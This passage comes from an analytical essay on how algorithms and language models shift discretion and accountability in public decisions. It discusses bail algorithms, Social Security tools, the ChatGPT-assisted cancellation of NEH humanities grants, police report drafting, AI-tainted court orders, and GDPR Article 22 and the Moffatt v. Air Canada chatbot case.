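Frequent overrides show that officials have kept their discretion, but not whether they use it well. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested how well judges use theirs, with data on 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 18 per cent of the algorithm's recommendations overall, including 12 per cent of those to release and 54 per cent of those to detain. They did take the recommendations into account, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detention.

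Court records do not show whether a judge was right to override the algorithm and detain someone it would have released, because a defendant in jail cannot miss court or commit a new offence outside. Angelova and colleagues solved this problem by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to defendants more or less at random within each shift. Each judge saw a similar mix of people, but some released far more of them than others. The most lenient judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so their records come close to showing how that whole group would behave. The researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate what would happen if a judge released the entire group.

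They could then compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Let *M*j be the share of judge *j*'s released defendants who miss court or are arrested again, and *M*s the share who would do so if the algorithm released the same number of people, starting with the lowest scores. The difference *M*j − *M*s measures how well the judge predicts misconduct compared with the algorithm. It is zero for a judge who prefers to release more people than the algorithm recommends but ranks them as it does, and positive for one who picks the wrong people to release.

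The judges' choices raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court administrator could not have told the two groups apart by counting overrides. The groups seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges reported giving more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, and the weaker judges to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent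 offence.

Even with hundreds of cases per judge, the estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify the better ones reliably, so the court would struggle to let only those judges override the algorithm. The court could ask the better judges what the algorithm leaves out, although people often misreport their reasons.

These results are relevant to the quality of judges' decisions only because the law in that city gave bail judges the single aim of releasing most people while limiting misconduct. Virginia's sentencing judges could also consider how much punishment a young person deserved. If Angelova and colleagues' method treated the Virginia judges' leniency as an error in prediction, it would misdescribe a disagreement about aims. The method would not work in the benefit office because the office has no equivalent of misconduct to count.

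### Social Security disability claims

The US Social Security Administration uses AI in work much closer to that of the benefit office. About 1,500 administrative law judges hear claimants' appeals in its disability programme, and researchers have found wide and apparently subjective differences between them since the 1970s. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes Insight, a program the agency built partly to make decisions more consistent. Insight flags about 30 kinds of possible error in a written decision, such as a citation to a rule for the wrong age group. It does not propose an outcome or tell staff how to correct an error.

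With Insight, the judge decides, a member of staff drafts the reasons, and the software checks the draft, which reverses the arrangement that critics of generated text fear. A judge can still find a claimant's account of her pain convincing. But Bell (2021) notes in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* that Insight also helps the agency identify judges whose decisions are out of line with their colleagues'. This can put pressure on judges who know about it, and they might move towards the average even if no one overrules their decisions.

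The agency had also narrowed its judges' discretion long before it used AI. A table of rules called "the grid" directs a finding of "disabled" or "not disabled" for combinations of age, education, work experience and remaining ability to work. Appeals staff later mapped the agency's policies onto a decision tree with about 2,000 types of outcome and made hundreds of changes to procedural guidance. Glaze and colleagues explain that software like Insight needs rules this specific. Someone who compared decisions before and after Insight could therefore easily credit the software with the effects of the rules.

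In another project, the agency used a model to estimate each pending claimant's chance of an award. It withheld these estimates from adjudicators to avoid influencing them, and used them only to move likely awards to the front of the queue. Officials said the model was useful for this, although it flagged 10 per cent of cases as likely awards when the usual rate of fully favourable decisions was 2.5 to 3 per cent.

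The order of the queue matters a great deal to claimants. Most of those who appealed between 2008 and 2019 waited over a year, and nearly 110,000 people died in that period before receiving a final decision. The agency could have put the oldest claims or the poorest claimants first. The officials who designed the queue chose instead to put claimants likely to win first, which is a defensible policy. This is a clearer case than Insight of discretion moving to designers, even though the model had no influence on whether any claim succeeded.

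The agency's internal studies link Insight to better drafting and faster work, but Glaze and colleagues report that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy have been limited. No comparison like Albright's has shown that judges decide differently because of Insight.

Bell expects agencies to have to choose whether an algorithm's answers should bind their officials. If the answers are binding, the agency needs fewer officials, and more of the work passes to data specialists, because they choose the training data and adjust the algorithm. Bell points out that managers may find these specialists harder to supervise than the officials they replaced. A manager who has handled claims can tell when an officer is too strict with carers, but may not notice when a change to the training data has the same effect.

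Young, Bullock and Lecy, in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, define discretion as carrying out tasks that require nontrivial decisions, and call it "artificial discretion" when a machine does this. They expect artificial discretion to help most with scale, cost and quality, and to raise serious concerns about equity, manageability and political feasibility. The definition is useful for comparing how people and machines perform a task, but less useful for determining who answers for the result. It makes a machine sound like an official to whom a legislature has given a choice, when the choice belongs to the agency that installed the machine.

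### Discretion in prompts, models and files

These court systems all produced scores and recommendations rather than prose. A score has a cut-off that a legislature can write into law and a researcher can find. When an agency uses a language model, the choices that settle doubtful cases may be spread across the prompt, the model selected and the documents it receives.

Suppose the benefit office instructs the model to accept any serious reason for missing an assessment, provided the claimant reports it within one working day. The woman who telephoned the morning after her father's fall will probably get her benefit. She probably won't if the model is instructed to accept a reason only when the claimant could not have called before the appointment. Whoever writes that instruction exercises the discretion that the rules gave to officers. A short prompt can set a whole policy, as did the one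 US officials used to screen humanities grants.

An agency can also change outcomes by changing the model. The models that rated news outlets differed most on those of middling credibility, and models that handle benefit claims may well differ most on doubtful excuses. If a manager switches to a cheaper model and it accepts fewer excuses, the switch has the same effect as moving Kentucky's cut-off, even if the manager regards it as a purchasing decision. No law or policy document need mention the change.

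Which documents to include may be the hardest of these choices to notice. If the software gives the model the claim form and the appointment record but not the notes of telephone calls, the model will treat the woman as having given no reason, however generous the prompt. An engineer might have left the notes out because they are in a different database. Nobody would then have exercised judgement about telephone calls, yet the omission can determine the outcome for everyone who explained themselves by telephone.

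Albright's main finding probably applies to language models, since it concerns how a recommendation affects someone who already has the information behind it. The effect could be larger for language models, because a Kentucky judge could override the recommendation with two words, whereas an officer who rejects a drafted refusal has to write or request another letter. An officer who accepts the draft can also cite its reasons if anyone complains. Both are reasons to expect more agreement, beyond the reliance on wrong advice found in laboratory experiments, but none of the court studies measured them.

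The high override rates are less likely to carry over to benefit officers, who have a manager and a daily target. Virginia's judges come up for reappointment only every eight years, and a bail judge can disagree with an algorithm without asking a supervisor. If judges with that much independence moved towards the recommendations, benefit officers might move further, and more of the discretion would pass to whoever wrote the prompt.

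*Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* argues that deciding which administrative choices to standardise is a constitutional question as well as a technical one, and that people should keep control of choices that involve fairness, equity or rights. On that view, officials who can explain their interpretation would still decide what "good reason" means.

An agency could measure the effect of its own prompts with Albright's method. When it changes the instruction on missed appointments, it could compare the change in refusals for missed appointments with the change in refusals on other grounds, where the instruction stayed the same. Or it could assign the old and new wordings to claims at random for a month and compare both the model's proposals and the officers' final decisions. The final decisions would show how much of the prompt's effect remains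 after review. Kentucky's cut-off appeared in a dated public law, but a contractor can reword a prompt within hours without announcing it. Either comparison therefore requires the agency to record which prompt, model and documents it used for each claim.

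## Case reports of generated text in official decisions

The best-documented case of generated text in an official decision is the mass termination of American humanities grants in April 2025. Outsiders seldom learn which prompt, model and documents were used in such a decision, but in this case they did, because people who lost their grants sued and a court made the government hand over its spreadsheets. Less is known about three other cases, which concern a military strike in Iran, police reports and two court orders.

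### How officials selected the humanities grants

Congress created the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) in 1965 to support research, teaching and public programmes. Normally, expert panels review applications, a council of private citizens makes recommendations and the chair decides. In early April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), the Authors Guild and other plaintiffs sued. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) reconstructed what had happened from emails, spreadsheets and depositions (sworn interviews taken before trial).

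In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) went through the grants made since January 2021 and rated each one's connection with DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh visited them from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had set up to cut spending. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or with grants before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On the day of the visit, Cavanaugh sent NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald, a list of 1,295 grants from Joe Biden's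 presidency and noted that their unspent $322 million could "presumably be clawed back".

Fox then used ChatGPT to find more grants to end among those that NEH staff had marked "not applicable". He pasted in each grant's short description from the spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to answer factually in less than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation. ACLS (2026) published an index of the exhibits, which gives the number of descriptions as 1,162 and includes another instruction, not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". Fox did not define DEI and was unsure what ChatGPT understood by it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

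The wording of the prompt made "yes" a likely answer. Almost any project in the humanities relates to diversity, equity or inclusion "at all", and 120 characters, or about twenty words, is too short to weigh a slight connection against the rest of a project. ChatGPT's answer was yes for a whaling museum that wanted an "inclusive" exhibition, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, the digitising of old Boston Pops concerts, and a history of how the plastics industry lobbied city governments. The explanation for the plastics project mentioned diversity, equity or inclusion only in a closing "#DEI". It ran to nearly 180 characters and contained the words "this description", so either ChatGPT did not follow the prompt or Fox used more than one version of it.

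McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred from Fox's repeated requests that he wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them. This is possible, but nobody tested it, and the words "at all" in the question could explain many of the same answers. Someone could still test it by resubmitting the 1,162 descriptions with a stricter question, such as whether promoting DEI is the project's main purpose, and counting how many answers change.

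The answers also differed by ethnicity in at least one pair of similar projects. ChatGPT answered that a reading programme for veterans in West Texas was not DEI because it "focuses on veterans", but that a discussion series about Chinese American veterans was DEI because it recognised their contributions. Fox testified that he had done nothing to stop ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI from discriminating by race.

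### Who chose and who signed

Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the NEH staff's ratings. According to ACLS, he labelled as DEI every grant the staff had flagged as at risk of promoting DEI or gender ideology. He then sent the lists to McDonald without telling him that ChatGPT had written the explanations.

McDonald objected to some of the cancellations. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that where the rationale made clear that a project had no DEI component, there was "no justification" for cancelling it. He added, "Either way, as you've made clear, it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected McDonald's recommendation. The day before McDonald's email, Fox had told him that they were "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later admitted that this was a tactic to speed things up.

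Fox sent the termination notices under McDonald's name from an address outside NEH's email system. McDonald had agreed to the use of his name and testified that DOGE staff had presumably typed the signature. The notice invited grantees to contact him "with only urgent questions". Under Davies's law, people are accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it, so by that standard McDonald was the wrong person to contact. NEH's chief information officer wrote to one grantee that DOGE had cancelled the award and that NEH staff "didn't realize it was happening".

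McDonald nevertheless testified that he "was the final decider". McMahon did not believe him, because McDonald had written otherwise in an email and could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not. ACLS describes one exhibit, a spreadsheet of "grants to keep", as the work of McDonald and Adam Wolfson, another senior NEH official. This is slight evidence that NEH had some say in what survived. But having some say in a few exceptions is far from controlling the terminations, and McDonald failed to save the other grants he thought Fox had mislabelled.

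Grantees never saw ChatGPT's explanations in their notices. The version McMahon reproduces is a standard letter saying that the grant no longer serves the agency's needs and priorities and that NEH is redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. It also says that the grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms, although nobody had found individual recipients non-compliant. Nobody had told the whaling museum that the word "inclusive" was the problem, so it could not have replied that an inclusive exhibition is one that welcomes visitors.

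### Whether ChatGPT made the choice or supplied the reasons

In some passages, McMahon describes Fox using ChatGPT to create rationales for ending grants, and in others she describes DOGE using those rationales to select grants. She did not need to choose between these descriptions, because she held the government responsible either way. But ChatGPT's answers replaced the officials' judgement if they had not already chosen which grants to end, and otherwise only gave them reasons to record.

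Much of the testimony suggests that they had already chosen. Fox said he used ChatGPT to "highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI, so he seems not to have been asking whether it did. McDonald said the aim was to start with "a clean slate" as far as possible. Wolfson testified that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted to end grants that did not fit the new administration's priorities, whether or not they related to DEI. The numbers in the court record also suggest that the DEI label made little difference to which grants survived.

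| Number of grants | What the number covers |
|---|---|
| 1,162 | Descriptions that Fox submitted to ChatGPT |
| About 1,477 | Grants on DOGE's lists to cancel |
| 1,057 | Grants that officials labelled DEI and terminated for that reason |
| About 40 | Biden-era grants that survived |

Of the 1,477 grants on the lists to cancel, about 420 were not among the 1,057 with a DEI label. Cavanaugh agreed that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list to keep, so this estimate assumes that none of the 40 survivors had a DEI label either. About 460 grants therefore had no label, and officials listed 420 of them, or 91 per cent, for cancellation. A DEI label raised a grant's chance of cancellation only from about 91 to 100 per cent. The estimate is rough, because the counts come from different lists and some of the labels came from NEH staff's ratings, but a "no" from ChatGPT would still have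 saved few grants.

ChatGPT's answers may have mattered more for particular grants. NEH staff had seen no connection with DEI in the projects they marked "not applicable", and a "yes" from ChatGPT asserted that there was one. The government could not name any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox read the descriptions, but McMahon found no evidence that they had meaningfully checked the explanations against them.

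The best reading is that people chose to end nearly everything awarded under Biden, but nobody decided whether each project deserved to continue. ChatGPT's text filled the column where a reviewer would have recorded those project decisions. This fits the critics' claim that a file can be complete even though nobody decided the case.

The case gives less support to their premise that readers cannot tell from the text whether anyone weighed the decision. McDonald saw that some of the rationales made no sense, even though he did not know that a model had written them. The lists went through anyway because he could not stop Fox and Cavanaugh. A better prompt and a newer model might have produced reasons that he would have accepted, even if nobody had thought harder about the grants.

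In his deposition, Fox defended several of ChatGPT's answers as his own view. He agreed that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black people in Louisiana after the Civil War, was DEI because "it's focused on a singular race". Such agreement would normally be weak evidence of how he had chosen, because the experiments on choice blindness found that people readily defend choices they never made. But Fox had put "BIPOC" (Black, Indigenous and people of colour) on his own keyword list before he met NEH's leaders, so he probably held something like this view whether or not ChatGPT had suggested it.

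### The government's defence and the ruling

The government argued that McDonald had made the final decision and that DOGE had only advised him. It also suggested that any classification of grants by viewpoint was done by ChatGPT, because Fox had used it only to bring out the context of the descriptions. McMahon rejected these arguments on 7 May 2026 and ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds. DOGE had no authority from Congress to end NEH grants. Ending them because of their perceived connection with DEI or the Biden administration violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Selecting them by race, religion, sex and similar characteristics violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection.

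McMahon called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers, so it could not treat the answers as someone else's work. She compared the argument to a lawyer filing a brief with invented citations and saying, "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT." In her view, AI-generated classifications become the government's own for constitutional purposes when it adopts them as part of its official actions.

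This part of the ruling was easy to reach because one official wrote the prompt and copied the answers. It would be harder to say who had set the criterion if a contractor had written the prompt and officials had rejected some of the answers. Even if Fox had read every application himself instead of using ChatGPT, he would have had no authority to end the grants, and the First Amendment would still have barred him from ending them for their viewpoint. McMahon did not rule on whether an agency with the necessary authority and a lawful criterion may use a language model to apply it.

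Judge McMahon ordered the government to rescind the termination letters but not to pay the grants immediately, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026). The government also may not reallocate the money, according to the law firm Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026). The ruling is most open to challenge over jurisdiction. The government had argued that the dispute was about contracts and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialised court, and it had already won partial or complete stays from the Supreme Court in two other grant disputes. A higher court could accept that argument without rejecting any of McMahon's findings about ChatGPT.

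The use of ChatGPT became known only because the plaintiffs pressed for documents. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its record of the decision. They contained nothing about keyword searches, generative AI or how the grants were selected. After McMahon ruled in December 2025 that this record was incomplete, the government produced about 3,700 more documents. The ACLS plaintiffs also sought sanctions over lost Signal messages, but McMahon refused because they had not shown that the loss had harmed their case or that the officials had intended it.

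### The strike on the school in Minab

In the grants case, the government tried to shift responsibility to a language model it had used. After the American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, public attention turned to a model that may not have been used to choose the target.

American forces hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school at least twice on the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of their campaign against Iran. In *Kill Chain*, Baker puts the death toll at 175 to 180, most of them girls aged seven to twelve. He writes that within days journalists were asking whether Claude had picked the target, and Congress had asked the Pentagon how much the military had relied on AI.

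In Baker's account, the error came from an outdated database. The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, before someone walled it off and turned it into a school. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as a military facility in a database that nobody had updated since at least 2013. Maven, the targeting system, processed that list. Its users can turn a point on a map into a formal detection with three clicks, and it then offers an officer ranked combinations of aircraft and weapons. Depending on the user, the chosen option goes to another officer for approval or straight to execution. Nobody checked Google Maps or Iranian business listings, both of which showed the school.

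Some parts of this account are better supported than others. The outdated listing is consistent with a remark Baker quotes from the Financial Times, in which a former senior defence official said the building had been "on a target list for years". Baker's claim that no language model selected the school is an inference from how Maven works, based on product demonstrations, conferences and training material, and he admits that a civilian can know only so much about the system. Maven also uses language models to summarise documents. One of them could have left a detail out of a summary of the file on the building, as a summary in the benefit office could leave out a telephone call, without selecting any target. Baker gives no evidence that this happened, but his description of the system does not rule it out.

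His claim that speed prevented anyone from checking is weaker. He writes that nobody was going to search for the school "at a thousand decisions an hour", but that figure was a goal from 2024, and he does not report the actual pace on 28 February. He also says American forces struck 6,000 targets in three weeks, an average of about 12 an hour. The pace may have been much higher on the first morning, and officers may have considered many targets they did not strike. But if the building had been on a list for years, someone could have checked it long before the war. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in 1999 also shows that errors in an outdated database can get through several rounds of review without a system like Maven.

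Baker also cites an Al Jazeera investigation from 3 March, whose headline called the targeting of the school "likely 'deliberate'". Officers who mistook it for a military building would also have aimed at it deliberately, so the two accounts conflict only if whoever approved the strike knew that the building was a school. Baker published his essay within about a month of the strike and cites no findings from an official inquiry, which would have access to the target file and the people who approved the strike.

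If Baker is right about the cause, blaming Claude would direct questions to Anthropic and away from whoever maintained the database, approved the target or decided how much checking targets needed. Nobody in the military would have had to plan this. Journalists and politicians were already interested in chatbots, and a question about Claude was easier to ask than one about a database that few of them had heard of.

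However, asking about a model does not always shield the people involved from scrutiny. A full answer to Congress about how the military had used AI would have to include which steps people had carried out and who they were. Blaming "bureaucracy" can also leave individuals unidentified. Baker repeatedly writes "someone decided", but he does not identify the officer who approved this strike or the office that should have corrected the entry. An inquiry would have to deal with what Bovens calls the problem of many hands whether or not a language model contributed.

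### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Police officers use generated text in far more routine work. In 2024 Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and body cameras, released Draft One, which uses a language model to turn the audio from an officer's camera into a draft report. The draft contains gaps for the officer to fill in. The officer then edits it and confirms that it is accurate.

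A prosecutor may rely on an arrest report when deciding whether to bring charges, and a defence lawyer may use it to question the officer at trial. The report should therefore contain what the officer saw and thought, much of which will not be on the audio. If an officer searched a car because the driver kept glancing at the glove compartment, the recording may include only the conversation. The officer has to notice that the glances are missing from a fluent draft and add them. An officer who reads the draft before recalling the events may also remember them partly as the draft describes them, though this is a conjecture from research on showing people advice first.

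In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported in *Axon's Draft One is Designed to Defy Transparency* that Draft One did not keep its original draft after an officer had copied the text into the department's records system and closed the window. Axon logged who used the product and when, but not the text it generated. An Axon product manager had said that this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for police departments and prosecutors. California has since passed a law that requires departments to keep the first draft.

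Without the first draft, nobody can tell which words the software wrote and which the officer changed. Suppose the report says that the driver "became agitated" and the video shows a calm man. The officer overlooked an error if the phrase was in the draft, but may have misremembered or lied if the phrase was the officer's own. A court might treat these very differently, but it would have only the final report and the officer's word to tell them apart. The officer is still easier to hold to account than the agency in the benefit case, because the officer signed the report by name, can be questioned about it in court, and made a recording that others can use to check some of it.

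In 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told local police that it would not accept reports written with AI. The office cited an otherwise excellent report that referred to an officer who had not been at the scene. That error was easy to confirm from other records, but a wrong word about someone's mood would be harder to confirm.

### Two withdrawn court orders

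In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers found errors in them. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. His opinion attributed quotations to cases that did not contain them and misstated the outcomes of some cases. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against DEI programmes in public schools and universities. His order named parties who were not in the case and misquoted the law.

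Both judges explained the errors in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, who published the letters in October 2025. Neals wrote that a law student working as an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, against the rules of his chambers and the student's law school. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to bring together public information from the case file. Wingate had earlier described the errors as clerical. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before their chambers' usual review. Neals then put his ban on AI in writing, and Wingate introduced a second review and required printed copies of the cases cited in a draft.

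These explanations don't establish how far each judge had decided the case before the draft existed. A judge may settle the outcome after reading the arguments and then ask a clerk to write it up, so that the model affects only the reasons. But invented material could affect the outcome if the judge forms a view while reading the clerk's draft. Wingate's corrected order still blocked the law, as one would expect if he had already made up his mind, but a judge who had relied on the faulty draft might also be reluctant to reverse himself in public.

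The judges were easier to hold to account than the officials in the grants case. Their names were on the rulings, the losing side could check the citations, and the judges could withdraw the rulings themselves. A senator could also ask them to explain, although he could not overturn a ruling. The judges explained by letter three months later, and the public learned which tools their staff had used only because the judges chose to answer. Without those letters, the errors might have passed for ordinary carelessness.

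### How failures come to light

Nobody can work out from these cases how often generated text leads to bad decisions. The expected number of known failures is the number of decisions in which officials use a language model, multiplied by the share that go seriously wrong and by the chance that outsiders discover such a failure and trace it to the model. With invented figures, two known failures could come from 1,000 court orders if 1 per cent went wrong and outsiders discovered a fifth of the failures. Two could also come from 100,000 orders if the failure rate were a fiftieth of that, 0.02 per cent, and outsiders discovered a tenth of the failures.

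Whether an error is discovered also depends on what kind of error it is and whom it harms. A lawyer can look up an invented quotation in minutes. The grantees had national organisations behind them and could afford a year of litigation. The woman whose benefit claim the agency refused would probably have neither the money to sue nor any reason to suspect a model had written her letter. Known cases will therefore tend to involve obvious errors and well-resourced victims, while a plausible letter that gives a poor claimant the wrong reason may go unnoticed.

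Successful uses are even harder to observe, because if a clerk uses a model to find a relevant precedent and checks it properly, the order looks like any other and prompts no inquiry. The grants case was also unusual in its haste, its political aim and the inexperience of the people who ran it, so an ordinary office with the same software might do much better.

To study ordinary use, researchers have to examine files not chosen for their failures and compare them with similar files that people wrote unaided. *No Man's Hand* (Adams et al., 2024) presents such a comparison, a randomised trial of the report-writing software Draft One with police officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. The software did not make the officers faster at writing reports, although saving time was one of its main selling points. A defendant would care more about the reports' accuracy, which would have to be measured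 by checking a random sample against the recordings.

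## How courts and statutes identify the decision-maker

When someone challenges a decision, a court has to establish who made it and who must put it right, so its ruling shows whether an organisation can escape responsibility by blaming its software. That argument failed for the US government in the humanities grants case, as did similar arguments by a German credit agency and a Canadian airline. It is harder for a court to tell whether an officer who approved a model's proposal did more than approve it. Several laws now try to specify how much more the officer must do.

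### A credit score that counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German company, sells scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. It gave a lender negative information about a woman known in the court papers as OQ, and the lender turned her down. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

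EU law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. If the courts had accepted that SCHUFA made no decision when it produced the score, nobody would have had to explain the refusal, because the bank had only received the score and could not have explained it. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) identified this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) and closed it by treating the score itself as the decision.

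Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software calculated it. For the third condition, the CJEU relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. When a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the company that produces the score is making an automated decision.

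The legal status of a score therefore depends on how other organisations use it. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that it was not obvious that a score could be a decision, and that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how banks behaved. The judgment gives no figure for "strongly", but its finding concerned what happened after a low score, which suggests looking at those cases rather than at how often banks and scores agreed overall. Suppose a model recommends refusing 200 of 1,000 benefit claims and allowing the other 800, and officers refuse 190 of the 200 and 120 of the 800. The officers agree with the model on 87 per cent of all claims, but only 5 per cent of the claims it recommends refusing succeed. By contrast, Virginia's judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations for an alternative to prison.

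SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, each deciding for itself how to use the data. A company that runs a language model on an agency's instructions will usually count as the agency's "processor" under the GDPR, which leaves the agency responsible. If the agency runs the model itself, there is no second organisation to hold responsible. Whether the decision falls outside Article 22 then depends on whether the agency's officer played a real enough part in it.

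### What Article 22 requires, and the plan to change it

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22(2) makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under Article 22(3), an organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22(4) allows decisions under any of these exceptions to be based on sensitive data, including health data, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A sickness benefit agency would need to meet that condition before a model could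 use a doctor's letter to refuse a claim.

Article 22(1) of the GDPR is worded as a right, but the CJEU reads it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The court also held that a national law authorising automated decisions must give people at least the protections in Article 22(3), even though that paragraph mentions only decisions based on contracts or consent.

An organisation can avoid all this by involving a person, so the meaning of "solely" matters. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, token involvement is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In the benefit office, the officer would have to read the note of the telephone call as well as the model's summary, and be free to allow the claim. A manager who gives that officer two minutes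 per file would have trouble showing that the review met this standard.

In 2025 the CJEU said more about what an explanation must contain. A telephone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that an organisation might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to the test of rerunning a file with one fact changed, which a fluent letter written by the model to fit the outcome would not satisfy. But the entitlement applies only to automated decisions under Article 22, so an agency that can show real human involvement does not owe this explanation.

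In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify EU law. The new version would list the circumstances in which fully automated decisions are allowed, and would let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that this moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi later welcomed a draft by the Council, which represents the member states, because it appeared to drop the change.

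The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, according to its press release, *Digital rulebook* (2026). *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times) and *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (Society for Computers & Law) list many amendments to the GDPR but none to Article 22. This is consistent with the earlier draft, though both articles are summaries and may omit some changes. Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position, so the existing text remains in force.

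### The airline and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said they could not. Moffatt bought tickets, applied for the reduced fare within a week and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay.

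In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

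The airline lost because it had been careless, not simply because the chatbot was wrong. Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, and so had to prove that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been negligent, that they had reasonably relied on the statement, and that they had lost money as a result. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly and corrected errors promptly might have had a better defence.

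Air Canada might also have relied on its contract with passengers, but it described the terms without producing them. It also gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the ruling does not establish that a language model wrote the advice. Steve Hedley, a law professor, told colleagues on a mailing list that the decision was low-level and its analysis superficial, and that he expected it to be the first of many (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). But the tribunal's reasoning follows ordinary principles, and a higher court would need a strong reason to treat a chatbot's words differently from a printed leaflet's.

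The ruling is much less certain to help someone whom a benefit agency had misled. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired US Navy welder had asked a government employee how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. He relied on the employee's outdated answer and lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court held that wrong advice could not entitle him to money that Congress had not authorised. If an American agency's chatbot told the woman in the benefit case that she had a week to explain her absence, when the statute allowed one day, she might get nothing even if everyone agreed that the agency was responsible.

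### Late reasons and contrived reasons

American courts judge an agency's order only on the grounds the agency gave when it made the order. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), in which the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped the managers of a utility company from profiting on shares they had bought while the company was reorganising. The commission said that court precedents required this, but the Supreme Court found that they did not. The commission's lawyers also argued that its own experience of such reorganisations justified the order. The Court refused to consider that argument because the commission had not given that reason when it made the order.

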